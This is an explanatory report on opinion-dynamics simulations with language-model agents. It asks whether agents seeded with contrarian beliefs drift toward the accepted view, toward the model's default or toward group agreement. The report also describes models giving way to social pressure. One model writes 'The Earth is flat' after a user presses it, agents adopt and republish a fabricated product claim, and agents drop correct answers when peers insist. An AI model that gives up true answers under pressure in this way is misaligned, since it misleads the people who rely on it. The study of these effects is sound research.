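# Do Language-Model Agents Given Contrarian Beliefs Drift Back to the Accepted View?

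## The question and how the simulations work

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a group change as its members influence one another. Since about 2023, researchers have simulated such groups using language-model agents. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that replies to text with text. An agent here is a language model with written instructions (a prompt) to speak as a particular character with a particular opinion. The agents exchange messages, and the researcher records how their stated opinions change.

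An agent's seeded belief is the opinion that the prompt assigns it at the start. A contrarian belief is a seeded belief that goes against the accepted view, meaning what experts, or most informed people, believe outside the simulation. Drift is the movement of an agent's expressed opinion away from its seeded belief over repeated exchanges. Agents often drift from contrarian beliefs. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found that agents tended to end up rejecting false claims whatever character they played. It is hard to tell what agents drift toward, because the truth, the opinion of the other agents and the answer the model would have given without the seeded belief can look alike to an observer.

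### Why simulate people who resist the accepted view

Some people keep rejecting well-supported claims after they hear the evidence. A simulation of how misinformation spreads needs agents that do the same, and Chuang and colleagues argue that this applies even to beliefs that harm the people who hold them. If every simulated climate denier changes their mind at the first counterargument, every information campaign will look successful.

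Health policy is one practical use for these simulations. Vaccine hesitancy, the delay or refusal of available vaccines, is on the World Health Organization's list of ten threats to global health. Governments must choose among mandates, payments and local ambassador programs, and real trials of these policies are slow and expensive. In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) built VacSim, a simulated society of 100 agents who read news, posts and policy announcements and say each week whether they would accept a vaccine. In early runs, the agents' attitudes changed drastically right at the start, so the researchers withheld each policy for the first five simulated weeks. They also rescaled the agents' answers to bring them closer to the 45% hesitancy that a real survey had found.

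Experiments on conspiracy theories also raise ethical concerns. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a chatbot argue for or against a theory that each participant was unsure about. Afterwards, they had to tell participants if the chatbot had deceived them and correct its false claims in a second conversation. Simulated participants don't need this debriefing. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) mentions modeling fringe behavior and predicting how online groups will respond to moderation rules as related uses of language models.

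Real believers do change their views, but usually only partly. In the experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a debunking conversation lowered belief by roughly 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an irrelevant conversation. The theories were about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. An agent that switches from firm belief to firm disbelief after a few messages simulates these people poorly.

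### What the older simulations left out

Before language models, researchers simulated opinion with agent-based models, programs in which many simple individuals follow rules and their interactions produce a social pattern. The method goes back to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes classical opinion models as representing each opinion with a number and updating it by a fixed rule. For example, an agent at −2 might move to −1 after hearing an agent at +2. The modeler can easily produce holdouts by giving some agents a heavy weight on their starting number, which keeps them near it for as long as the program runs.

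Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, report that social scientists criticized these models because their rules rarely had room for beliefs, memories, storytelling or past interactions. The rules also often came from the modeler's intuition, with little link to data. Chuang and colleagues add that a message in such a model is a number, without wording or argument, and that the agents lack the variety of background, ideology and personality found in real people.

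Classical models also leave out what the opinions are about, and this omission matters more for drift than the others. Their rules treat −2 on "the Earth is round" exactly as they treat −2 on "Bach is greater than Stravinsky", so a flat-earther is at no disadvantage for being wrong. A language model's training text includes a great deal about the shape of the Earth, and any leaning this text leaves in the model can affect every character it plays. Researchers also cannot open the program and read the rule for opinion change. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) point out in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* that the causes of opinion change are now in the model's trained weights, where they are harder to see. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may worsen the old problem of checking simulations against reality.

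### One simulation, step by step

The design of Chuang and colleagues is a useful example because its parts recur in most later work. It uses ten agents, all running on the same model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments), and one claim. The prompts call this claim "Theory XYZ" to reduce the effect of wording differences between topics. In one version, Theory XYZ is that global warming is a government conspiracy.

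The researchers first write a persona for each agent, giving it a name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, political leaning and seeded belief. For example, Maya Jackson is a 29-year-old marketing specialist and a strong Republican with a strongly negative opinion of XYZ, a placeholder for the topic. Olivia Garcia, a strong Democrat who manages a non-profit program, has a strongly positive opinion of it. The researchers use the same personas for every topic, so when XYZ is the claim that climate change is a hoax, a strong Democrat is among its firmest supporters. This mismatch may make the seeded belief harder for the agent to maintain, but the experiment doesn't settle whether it does.

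The prompt also describes each agent as alone in a room, unable to look anything up or ask anyone else. Without this part of the prompt, about 15% of the messages the researchers sampled drew on things from outside the simulation, including a "fascinating article" that did not exist.

The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a listener. It prompts the speaker to write a tweet about XYZ that reflects the character's "honest belief". It then shows the listener the tweet as a stranger's post and prompts it to reason step by step and state its current honest belief. A second language model scores this response with a whole number from −2 (strongly negative about XYZ) to +2 (strongly positive). The program stores the score and updates both agents' memories. It runs these steps 100 times, picking a new pair each time, so each of the ten agents listens ten times on average and keeps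 the same score between those turns.

The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the program includes the character's past in each prompt. With cumulative memory, the program adds every tweet and reaction to a growing record. With reflective memory, it asks the agent to sum up its experience in a few sentences, and that summary replaces the earlier one. Either way, if an agent writes "I am less sure now", its next prompt includes that remark alongside the original persona. The phrase "honest belief" is also ambiguous, since a model could answer for the character or give its own usual answer.

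Other teams set up their simulations differently. Brockers and colleagues use only two agents, who argue for five rounds, and instill the seeded belief with a monologue that the same model wrote in advance. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) gives each of ten agents a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic skeptical of electric cars, and has all of them write and read in each of 20 rounds. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a network, where each reads up to ten posts from its neighbors, writes a private justification and then posts. The prompt restates the seeded belief every time. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) models each agent on a real participant in a four-person discussion, using that person's demographic profile,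 opening opinion and written reasons for it.

### Turning text into a number

Every result about drift depends on how the researcher scores an opinion, and what a score means depends on the wording of the claim. A score of +2 means the agent agrees with the claim, so it represents the accepted view on "the climate is warming" but a contrarian belief on "global warming is a hoax".

The loop above uses a classifier, a separate model that reads what an agent has written and assigns a score. The classifier that Chuang and colleagues used matched the majority rating of three human raters on 84 of 100 replies, and most of its errors were off by one point. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports a similar check of newer models against labeled Reddit discussions, with agreement well above chance. However, a classifier must give one number even to a reply that takes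 no single position. For example, Chuang and colleagues print a sample reply scored +2, which means strong support for the hoax theory. In it, the agent says that it strongly believes in the scientific consensus on climate change and, a few lines later, that it still believes global warming is a government conspiracy.

A survey puts questions to the agent directly. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues use six statements about subsidies for electric cars, three in favor and three against, which agents rate from 1 to 7. They subtract the midpoint, 4, from each rating, divide by 3, and flip the sign if the statement opposes subsidies. The agent's score is a weighted average of the results, so an agent that agrees strongly with every statement scores 0 rather than appearing to favor subsidies. A change in survey answers doesn't prove peer influence, because answers can also change without any discussion.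 In a no-discussion control, where the same agents answered repeatedly and never heard each other, the dispersion of opinions, meaning their standard deviation at one moment, rose from 0.47 to 0.60 for agents running on GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 for agents running on Claude Opus 5.

Researchers can measure an agent's opinion from the probabilities behind its written reply. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and Brockers and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate a weighted average of the five answers from −2 to +2. They leave the question out of the agents' memory so that asking it does not alter the conversation. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, uses the same idea to measure an agent's degree of belief in a claim as a two-digit percentage. The method picks up small shifts that a single written answer would hide, but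 the probabilities can disagree with what the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities for the first piece of an answer heavily misrepresent the full text. It raised particular doubt about sensitive questions, which models often refuse to answer. Many contrarian beliefs concern questions of this kind.

Text similarity can measure a post's stance without a question or a judge. Probine and colleagues convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its stance, and do the same for one sentence in favor of the claim and one against. A post's score is its similarity to the sentence in favor minus its similarity to the sentence against. When they compared the scores with their own ratings of 100 posts about climate change, the scores were accurate for posts that strongly agreed that humans cause warming but noisier for skeptical posts, which are the kind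 contrarian agents are supposed to write.

### Three meanings of "consensus"

Papers on this subject use "consensus" in several senses, sometimes within a few lines. In the abstract of Chuang and colleagues' paper, agents reach "consensus in line with scientific reality", meaning that they agree with one another. The abstract then refers to "resistance to consensus views", meaning the views that scientists hold.

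This report distinguishes between the accepted view, the model default and group agreement. The accepted view is the one accepted in the real world, outside the simulation. The model default is the opinion a language model gives when a researcher asks it with no persona and no prior conversation. Group agreement means that the agents in one simulation hold nearly the same opinion, whatever it is, so the dispersion of their opinions is near zero.

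The accepted view, the model default and group agreement often coincide on settled scientific questions, which makes them easy to confuse, but they differ elsewhere. Brockers and colleagues had agents discuss twelve statements and found that their opinions converged near the scientific position on questions that have one, and nearer the neutral point on matters of taste such as pizza versus sushi. These end points broadly matched the model default, which exists even on the pizza question, where there is no accepted view. Groups can also agree on a falsehood. Dhayalkar measured how eight small open models revise a belief after hearing a peer, and used the measurements to simulate large populations. For four of the eight models, the populations reached confident agreement on false claims. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues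 (2026) found that agents typically came to agree, but that their final opinions hardly depended on their initial ones.

### Seven against three

A small example shows how to use a conversation to distinguish between the possible causes of drift. Ten agents discuss a true claim, such as "the climate is warming". Seven start at −2, a contrarian belief, and three at +2, the accepted view. Their mean starting belief is (7 × −2 + 3 × 2) / 10 = −0.8.

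If agents average, each moves part of the way toward whatever it hears and counts all the others equally. The seven move up, the three move down, and the movements cancel, so the group is expected to meet at −0.8. If agents yield to the majority instead, the three give in and the mean falls to about −2. This is called conformity, which means changing a stated opinion because others hold a different one, not because of their arguments. A pull toward the accepted view raises the mean. If each agent covers a tenth of its remaining distance to +2 every time it listens, the mean passes zero after four turns each and reaches about +1.0 after ten.

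| What moves the agents | Final mean, seven at −2 and three at +2 | Final mean, three at −2 and seven at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Yielding to the majority | about −2 | about +2 |
| Pull to the accepted view | positive | positive |

The last column shows why the contrarians should be in the majority. If they were the minority, every explanation would predict a positive score, so we could learn little about how a group ended near the truth.

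The mean opinion alone doesn't show whether the agents have converged. If seven agents start at −2 and three at +2, the mean is −0.8 whether they all keep their opinions or average them fully, but the dispersion stays at 1.83 in the first case and falls to zero in the second. A single run can also end with a positive mean by chance. If every listener simply copies the latest speaker, the group eventually agrees at −2 in 70% of runs and at +2 in the other 30%, so the mean over many runs is still −0.8.

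Chuang and colleagues ran a similar simulation, with eight agents at one extreme on global warming and two at the other, and the group shifted toward the accepted view. Neither averaging nor yielding to the majority would produce that shift when the eight are the contrarians. But a positive score on one true claim could reflect drift toward either the accepted view or the model's default. In Dhayalkar's simulation, twelve agents running on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, discussed a false claim, and their belief in it fell, although averaging would have raised it toward the starting mean. On that claim alone, the agents appeared to be correcting an error. But groups running on the same model also ended up doubting a true claim, because the model leans toward disbelief in general.

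## Experiments with claims known to be false

A researcher can distinguish drift toward the truth from general disbelief by testing a true and a false version of the same claim. Agents that track the truth should accept the true version about as firmly as they reject the false one. Chuang and colleagues (preprint 2023, published 2024) worded each of their claims both ways.

### Fifteen facts, each worded twice

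The 15 facts fall into three groups of five. The science topics are the shape of the Earth, whether humans lived alongside Tyrannosaurus rex, communication with the dead, palm reading and global warming. The history topics are the Moon landings, the fall of the twin towers, US unemployment in 2016, the Holocaust and Barack Obama's birthplace. The common-sense topics are things hardly anyone disputes. For example, one claim is "fire is cold" in its false version and "fire is hot" in its true version.

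Each run consisted of the usual 100 exchanges among ten GPT-3.5 agents, with scores from −2 to +2. At the end, the researchers calculated the mean of the ten scores, which they call bias, and the dispersion, which they call diversity. In the standard runs, two agents started at each of the five scores, so bias started at 0 and diversity at 1.49.

Averaged over the 15 topics, agents who discussed false claims ended at a mean of −1.33, and agents who discussed true claims ended at +0.52. Dispersion fell to 0.60 for false claims and 0.66 for true ones, so the agents moved much closer together but did not fully agree. The means were almost the same when agents kept a short running summary of the conversation instead of a full record (−1.37 for false claims and +0.60 for true ones). These figures come from runs with plain prompts. Groups stayed more divided when the prompt told agents to favor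 information that fit their beliefs.

All ten agents ended at −2 on the claim that global warming is a government conspiracy, and all ten ended at +2 on the claim that it is real. With 20 agents and 200 exchanges, the means were −1.80 and +1.65.

Across the 15 topics, the evidence that agents reject false claims is much stronger than the evidence that they accept true ones. The mean for false claims is nearly eight standard errors below zero, while the mean for true claims is less than two standard errors above it. Chuang and colleagues found that opinions of true wordings were significantly more positive than opinions of false ones, but this difference would also appear if agents rejected false claims and stayed neutral about true ones.

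The two final means give a rough split between a pull toward the accepted view and a lean for or against any claim at all. Changing the wording from false to true reverses the sign of the pull but not of the lean. If the two effects simply add up, half the difference between the means estimates the pull, and half their sum estimates the lean. Across all 15 topics, the pull is (0.52 + 1.33) / 2, or about 0.93, and the lean is (0.52 − 1.33) / 2, or about −0.41.

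| Model and topics | Final mean, false wording | Final mean, true wording | Pull toward the accepted view | Lean for (+) or against (−) any claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all 15 | −1.33 | +0.52 | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, science | −1.70 | +0.60 | 1.15 | −0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, history | −1.12 | +0.22 | 0.67 | −0.45 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | −1.16 | +1.18 | 1.17 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4, science | −1.48 | +1.00 | 1.24 | −0.24 |
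| Vicuna-33B, all 15 | −0.38 | +0.58 | 0.48 | +0.10 |

The three GPT-3.5 categories average +0.67 for true claims, whereas the paper reports +0.52 for all 15. The paper doesn't explain this mismatch, but the lean is negative with either figure.

The pull toward the accepted view varies in size but is positive in every row, so general disbelief cannot explain the results by itself. Chuang and colleagues also used GPT-4 and Vicuna, an open model, to check that the pattern was not specific to GPT-3.5. They ran GPT-4 on the science topics only, which cost about $500, and it behaved like GPT-3.5 but leaned less against claims. The Vicuna agents moved in the same directions but much less. A group at −0.38 is close to neutral about claims such as "the Earth is flat", so it has returned only weakly to the truth.

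### Ten agents who all start out wrong

In the standard runs, some agents held the accepted view from the start and might have persuaded the others. Chuang and colleagues ruled this out in two further runs on global warming. In one, all ten agents began by strongly endorsing the claim that global warming is a hoax, but the group quickly abandoned this belief and ended at −1.3. In the other, all ten began by strongly rejecting the claim that global warming is real, and the group moved only from −2 to −1.2.

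Both groups began as unanimous climate deniers, and the main difference between them was the wording of the claim. The group with the hoax wording moved 3.3 points and crossed to the other side of the scale. The group with the true wording moved 0.8 points and, after 100 exchanges, still denied that the planet is warming. A researcher who used only one wording would conclude either that contrarian beliefs collapse or that they mostly survive, depending on which wording it was.

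Chuang and colleagues conclude that the model's bias toward the truth is robust to the starting opinions. Their results support this for the direction of the drift, since both groups moved toward the accepted view, but not for its size. Agents readily drop a false claim they are prompted to endorse, but are much slower to accept a true claim they are prompted to reject.

A fixed lean against all claims doesn't fully explain the difference. When the starting opinions were balanced, the same two wordings gave opposite results, −2 and +2. In the unanimous groups, no agent voiced the accepted view. When two of the ten agents began by affirming that global warming is real, the group did come to accept it. The model seems able to reject the hoax claim unprompted, but it seems to need to read an affirmation of warming before it will affirm it too. One possible reason is that the phrase "a conspiracy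 by governments worldwide" marks the claim as misinformation, whereas the true wording contains no such cue. With only one topic, it is hard to say whether this holds more generally.

The two wordings are also not exact opposites, because a person can think that governments are not conspiring and still doubt that the climate is warming. An average of −1.3 on the hoax claim therefore doesn't show that the agents accept climate science.

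### The same agents without a conversation

In the unanimous hoax group, every agent began as a firm believer, and the prompt told each one that it could rely only on its initial belief and on what strangers tweeted. The first doubts must therefore have come from the model itself, although other agents may then have amplified them.

Agents also tended to drift toward the accepted view when they didn't interact. In one control, Chuang and colleagues gave the agents their usual personas and seeded beliefs, then asked each one for its opinion ten times without showing it any tweets. In another, they also removed the personas and seeded beliefs and asked the model the same question ten times to measure its default opinion. These controls show that drift doesn't require peers. The paper gives no figures for how much further or faster agents drift when they do interact, but later experiments compare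 the two directly.

The results also don't show that personas are irrelevant, although people often summarize the paper this way. The researchers used one set of personas and did not analyze whether some changed their beliefs more than others. They list political leaning as a question for future work.

### Why agents reject more readily than they affirm

Chuang and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the classifier scoring the replies was too negative, because its disagreements with human raters showed no systematic bias. They speculate that training focused more on teaching the model to refute false information than on teaching it to endorse true information.

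The results on common-sense topics suggest a narrower version of this guess. GPT-3.5 agents accepted "fire is hot" and similar claims about as firmly as they rejected the false versions. If training had taught the model to refute falsehoods in general, the imbalance should appear here too. Training may instead have taught the model to refute falsehoods that circulate, such as Moon-landing denial, whereas people have little need to refute the claim that fire is cold.

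The wording of the true claims may also matter. Three of the five true science claims are denials, such as that it is not possible to predict someone's future from their palm. To support this claim, an agent has to take a positive view of a negative statement. None of the true common-sense claims contains a "not", and only one of the true history claims does. But the history topics show nearly as much lean as the science topics, so negation is at most part of the explanation.

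Every prompt also introduces the claim as "Theory XYZ", which makes even the Moon landings sound like a stranger's proposal. In one sample reply, an agent declines to accept the hoax theory "without substantial evidence". An agent that cannot look anything up has no more evidence for a true theory than for a false one, so ordinary caution would lower the scores of both.

A similar tendency appears in single questions without any conversation. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several wordings. The models tended to disagree with what a question stated, whereas people tend to agree in surveys. GPT-4o chose the negative option (for example, that a sentence is not a definition) 1,265 times when the question offered two options neutrally, and answered "no" 2,145 times when the question asked for a yes or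 no.

Braun interprets this as a bias toward the word "no" regardless of its meaning, but the counts seem to fit a bias against the stated claim better. When the question was "Do you disagree?", GPT-4o had to answer "yes" to reject the claim, and it did so 1,918 times, still far more than 1,265. The other four models showed the same pattern. Such a bias would produce the asymmetry that GPT-3.5 agents show, but one-word answers to legal questions are very different from a conversation about the Moon landings.

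### Do newer models behave the same way?

No study appears to have repeated this design with models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still treat the GPT-3.5 result as a property of language-model agents in general. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) describes the bias as a critical limitation that simulations must correct, and *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites the GPT-3.5 study for agents' bias toward accurate consensus.

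The closest thing to a rerun is Dhayalkar's study, which used eight small models, mostly from 2024. The claims included 15 true ones and 15 widely believed falsehoods, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. The true and false claims concern different facts. The agents don't argue freely, because they receive a peer's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a fixed message.

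The effect of an exchange differed greatly between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, an exchange raised belief in true claims by an average of 0.19 and lowered belief in false ones by 0.09, which is consistent with a pull toward the truth. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, it raised belief in true claims by 0.23 and in false ones by 0.25. This model tends to agree with any claim, the opposite of GPT-3.5's tendency.

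Small differences of this kind add up over many exchanges. In groups of twelve agents that discussed false claims for eight rounds, average belief ended at 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.47 for Mistral-7B, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B. Not all language models drift toward the truth, then, at least at this size. The largest of these models has 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models.

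### False claims that spread

The strongest evidence against a general return to the truth comes from *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a study of shared false memories. The researchers invented 540 claims, from highly plausible to impossible, about things that don't exist. One of the highly plausible claims is that Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in 2022.

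Each simulation has six agents. One, the fabricator, has instructions to promote the claim and never change its view. The other five have no seeded belief and judge the claim. In each of ten rounds, every agent searches a simulated web, reads messages from its neighbors, states whether it accepts the claim, rejects it or is uncertain, and updates a private memory. Every round, the fabricator and any other agent that has accepted the claim each publish an article supporting it. Later searches can return these articles.

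When the researchers asked the models about the claims directly, with no messages or search results, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, acceptance among the five ordinary agents was far higher for all ten models. Across three network layouts, it averaged 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.4% for GPT-5.5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

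One published transcript follows a GPT-5.5 agent judging the wristband claim. In the first round, its search returns three pages, and the only one that mentions the Rowan is the fabricator's article. The agent answers that it is uncertain because it has no independent evidence. In the second round, it receives a message from a neighbor that accepts the claim. It then accepts the claim too and publishes an article about the product.

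The false beliefs also lasted. In runs with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator at round 5 but left its articles online. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. The agents showed no sign of drifting back to disbelief on their own, although five rounds is a short time.

Corrections reduced acceptance of false claims more than warnings did. With no defense, 84.4% of Qwen3-8B agents accepted the claim. The share was 79.7% when the prompt reminded agents to judge independently, and 83.4% when labels marked the genuine web pages as official. Adding an article that refuted the claim reduced it to 57.1%, and telling every agent that the claim was false reduced it to 27.8%.

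An earlier study from the same year used real facts. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, and then again after other agents had agreed on a particular wrong answer and supplied made-up support for it. In groups without special roles, 15% of Claude 4 Sonnet's originally correct answers became wrong, compared with 27% for GPT-5 and 67% for Qwen3-235B.

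### What could explain the clash

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Chuang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Well-known falsehoods | Claims about invented things | Wrong answers to factual questions |
| Who promotes them | Agents free to change their minds | One agent told never to change | All the other agents |
| Support for them | Tweets | Messages and searchable articles | Messages with made-up details |
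| Starting view of the agents under test | Assigned by the prompt | The model's own | The model's own |

The articles appear to explain much of the difference. Yu and colleagues switched off parts of their simulation for Qwen3-8B. With web search alone, acceptance was 85.0%, as high as in the full simulation. With conversation alone, which is closest to the tweets in the older design, it was 27.5%. In a further test without any interaction, acceptance was 88.1% when just one of ten search results was a planted article. Most of what looks like a belief spreading through a group is therefore individual agents trusting their search results. Conversation alone still moved some agents toward the false claims, since 27.5% is well above the 4.1% that the same model accepted when asked directly.

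The quality of the articles may also matter. When the small Qwen3-8B model played the fabricator, 10.0% of Claude Opus 5 agents accepted the claims, compared with 47.2% in the same network when Claude Opus 5 was the fabricator. The comparison is rough because the Qwen3-8B runs used a sample of 100 claims. Llama agents, however, became more accepting when the fabricator changed to Qwen3-8B.

The experiments also differ in who holds the false belief at the start. The older one tests whether an agent keeps a false belief its prompt assigns, while the newer ones test whether an agent with no assigned belief adopts a false one from others. A model could fail both tests by dropping the hoax theory it is supposed to hold and accepting a wristband that doesn't exist. The believers in the older design can also change their minds, so a group can lose all its advocates for the false claim, whereas the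 fabricator continues until the researchers silence it.

Obscurity is the most obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. GPT-3.5's training text must have contained many refutations of the flat-Earth theory, whereas no training text could refute claims about the Smart Band Rowan. When a model doesn't accept such a claim, the reason may only be that the product was absent from its training text. Acceptance does fall when a claim conflicts with a model's existing knowledge. Across four Qwen models, it was lower in mathematics (72.4%) than in commerce (98.1%), and lower for impossible claims than for the most plausible ones (82.4% versus 97.8%), though 82.4% is still very high for claims that cannot be true.

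The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that models give up familiar facts only somewhat less often than specialized ones during a conversation, but are more likely to return to them afterwards. Models answering alone got 9.4% of general-knowledge questions wrong. After hearing the group, they gave up 48% of their correct answers on general knowledge and 59% on specialized knowledge. The researchers then had each model summarize the discussion and answer again in a new conversation with only that summary. The share of correct answers lost fell to 24% for general knowledge and 50% for specialized knowledge.

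Persuasion can change a model's answer even about the shape of the Earth. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) includes a conversation in which a user offers DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 no evidence but asks it to trust the user's judgment over its own. The model resists at first but eventually writes "The Earth is flat."

Memory explains less than we might expect. GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same results with full records as with running summaries. In the search experiments, adding private memory to conversation raised acceptance only from 27.5% to 29.8%. Xu and colleagues found that summaries usually weakened false beliefs. With summaries, the share of lost answers fell from 27% to 3% for GPT-5, but rose from 62% to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B. They report an even lower figure for GPT-5, 1.67%, when the misleading agents played special roles such as expert and doubter, but the overall error rate they give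 for that condition, 39.33%, is too high to be consistent with it. If summaries usually weaken false beliefs, the beliefs in the wristband and similar inventions may have lasted because the agents could still find the false articles.

No experiment yet combines the two designs. One useful test would be to give Chuang and colleagues' agents a searchable web with planted articles about the claim that climate change is a hoax. Another would be to assign agents a belief in the Smart Band Rowan and let them talk without search. If they kept that belief, it would suggest that agents drift away from a falsehood only when the model has already learned that it is false.

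Some measures can also miss false claims that survive. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four models wrote short articles about twelve factual questions over five rounds, using a mixture of accurate and inaccurate material. In one condition, each round's articles became source material for the next. In the other, the models instead received outside material with the same balance of true and false accounts. By the last round, feeding the articles back had raised the share that contained the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.33 points. The models often reported the false claim as something that others believed. An opinion score would count this as movement toward the accepted view, even though more readers would encounter the false claim.

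## Experiments on political and value questions

Nearly everyone accepts that the Earth is round, but there is no accepted view on how serious a problem racism is or how much money should go to housing. If agents drift from a seeded belief on such a question, they can't be returning to a truth that experts agree on. They may be drifting toward the model's default opinion, a compromise between the opinions in the group, or the majority opinion.

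### Republicans, Democrats and an agent with no party

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) staged debates between Republican and Democratic agents about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They chose these topics because a 2023 Pew Research Center survey had found that the parties differed sharply on them. The language model wrote 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas, each with a background story that included positions on all four topics.

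Before the debate and after each round, the researchers had every agent rate the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. They kept these ratings out of the conversation, so agents never saw one another's ratings or their own earlier ones. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different personas and averaged the ratings. The main results come from a version of GPT-3.5. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, behaved similarly.

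Some debates included a third, "default" agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". Its ratings approximate the model's default, although even this instruction gives it a slight persona. The default agent's ratings stayed steady throughout, and the partisan agents moved toward them. On racism, gun violence and climate change, the default agent leaned toward the Democrats, and the Republican agents moved well away from their starting position. On illegal immigration, it stood between the parties, and both sides moved toward it. Most of the movement came in the first round, and little came after the third.

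The agents softened their positions more than they switched sides. In one published debate, a Republican agent called Andrew first doubts that human activity alone causes climate change. By his third turn he is "open to finding a solution that balances both sides", but he still considers illegal immigration more urgent than climate change.

The partisan agents still drifted toward the default agent's positions when the researchers removed it. Peer influence could explain the drift in three-way debates, where a Republican agent was outnumbered two to one whenever the default agent leaned toward the Democrats, but a debate between two agents has no majority. That leaves only compromise and the model default as explanations, and they predict different movements. Suppose the Republican agent rates racism at 2, the Democratic agent rates it at 10, and the model default is 8. A compromise would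 bring both to 6, whereas drift toward the default would move the Republican by six points and the Democrat by two. Mistral's three-way debates showed a similar imbalance, in which the partisan farther from the default agent moved and the nearer one hardly did.

### Debates within one party

Debates between two Republican agents are a stronger test because the majority opinion and the average opinion are both Republican, so if the agents only influenced each other, they would have no reason to become less Republican. Yet when Taubenfeld and colleagues paired Republican agents, the agents' ratings became more moderate and moved toward the default agent's, whether or not the default agent took part. Pairs of Democrats also moved toward the default agent's ratings. In an experiment in England, by contrast, discussion among like-minded human partisans increased polarization.

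Two results count against the explanation that conversation softens all strong opinions, whatever the model's default. In the Mistral debates, the partisan near the default hardly softened. And when the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on a Republican agent's answers without changing the personas, the agents' ratings shifted toward Republican positions, including less concern about climate change.

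In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) ran a similar test on nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with eight American political topics. Two agents with the same strong opinion exchanged 20 short messages, and a classifier scored the stance of each message that expressed an opinion. Pairs of conservative agents often produced liberal messages, while the reverse was rare. When agents using the open model Mixtral discussed climate change, 92% of the conservative conversations contained a message with the opposite stance, but none of the liberal ones did. The figure was 96% for conservative groups of five agents and 86% for groups of ten.

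When the researchers asked the same partisan agents single questions, most of the models had stayed in character. Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that conversation exposes a bias that questionnaires miss. But the scoring exaggerates this contrast, because the questionnaire score averages ten answers while the conversation score uses only the most extreme departure in each conversation. The program also rewrites an agent's prompt to match each newly detected opinion, so one stray message or classifier error can change what the agent is supposed to believe from then on.

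The researchers also rescored the Mixtral conversations with a different classifier, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The figure for conservative agents barely changed, at 93%, but 30% of the liberal conversations now contained a switch. The conservative drift is therefore well supported in this case, but the claim that liberal agents never drift depends on the classifier.

The same asymmetry appears after a single exchange. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired agents with identical opinions and found that right-leaning agents sometimes switched sides, while left-leaning agents did not. They also found that many agents wrote things that contradicted their own seeded beliefs. For example, one supposedly neutral agent wrote "I strongly support the Democratic party". These contradictions were more frequent among right-leaning agents.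 Some agents that appear to have been persuaded may therefore have failed to express their seeded beliefs in the first place.

### Why the model default explains more than the truth

Chuang and colleagues interpreted the drift of their GPT-3.5 agents as a bias toward the truth, but on settled facts the model's default view is usually also the true one. Agents also drift in debates about racism and illegal immigration, where the drift is harder to attribute to a bias toward the truth. Taubenfeld and colleagues argue that agents move toward the model's built-in bias whether or not it is scientifically valid.

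This explanation covers the experiments on false claims too, whereas one based on truth would need another mechanism for the political debates. Unlike a truth-based explanation, it also implies that agents should drift into error when the model's default view is wrong, as happened in Dhayalkar's simulations, where groups running on a skeptical small model came to doubt a true claim.

Truth may still matter indirectly. Developers train models to answer factual questions correctly, which may make a model's default view firmer on those questions than on immigration. None of the political experiments compares how strongly models return to their defaults on the two kinds of question.

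### Splitting the difference over a budget

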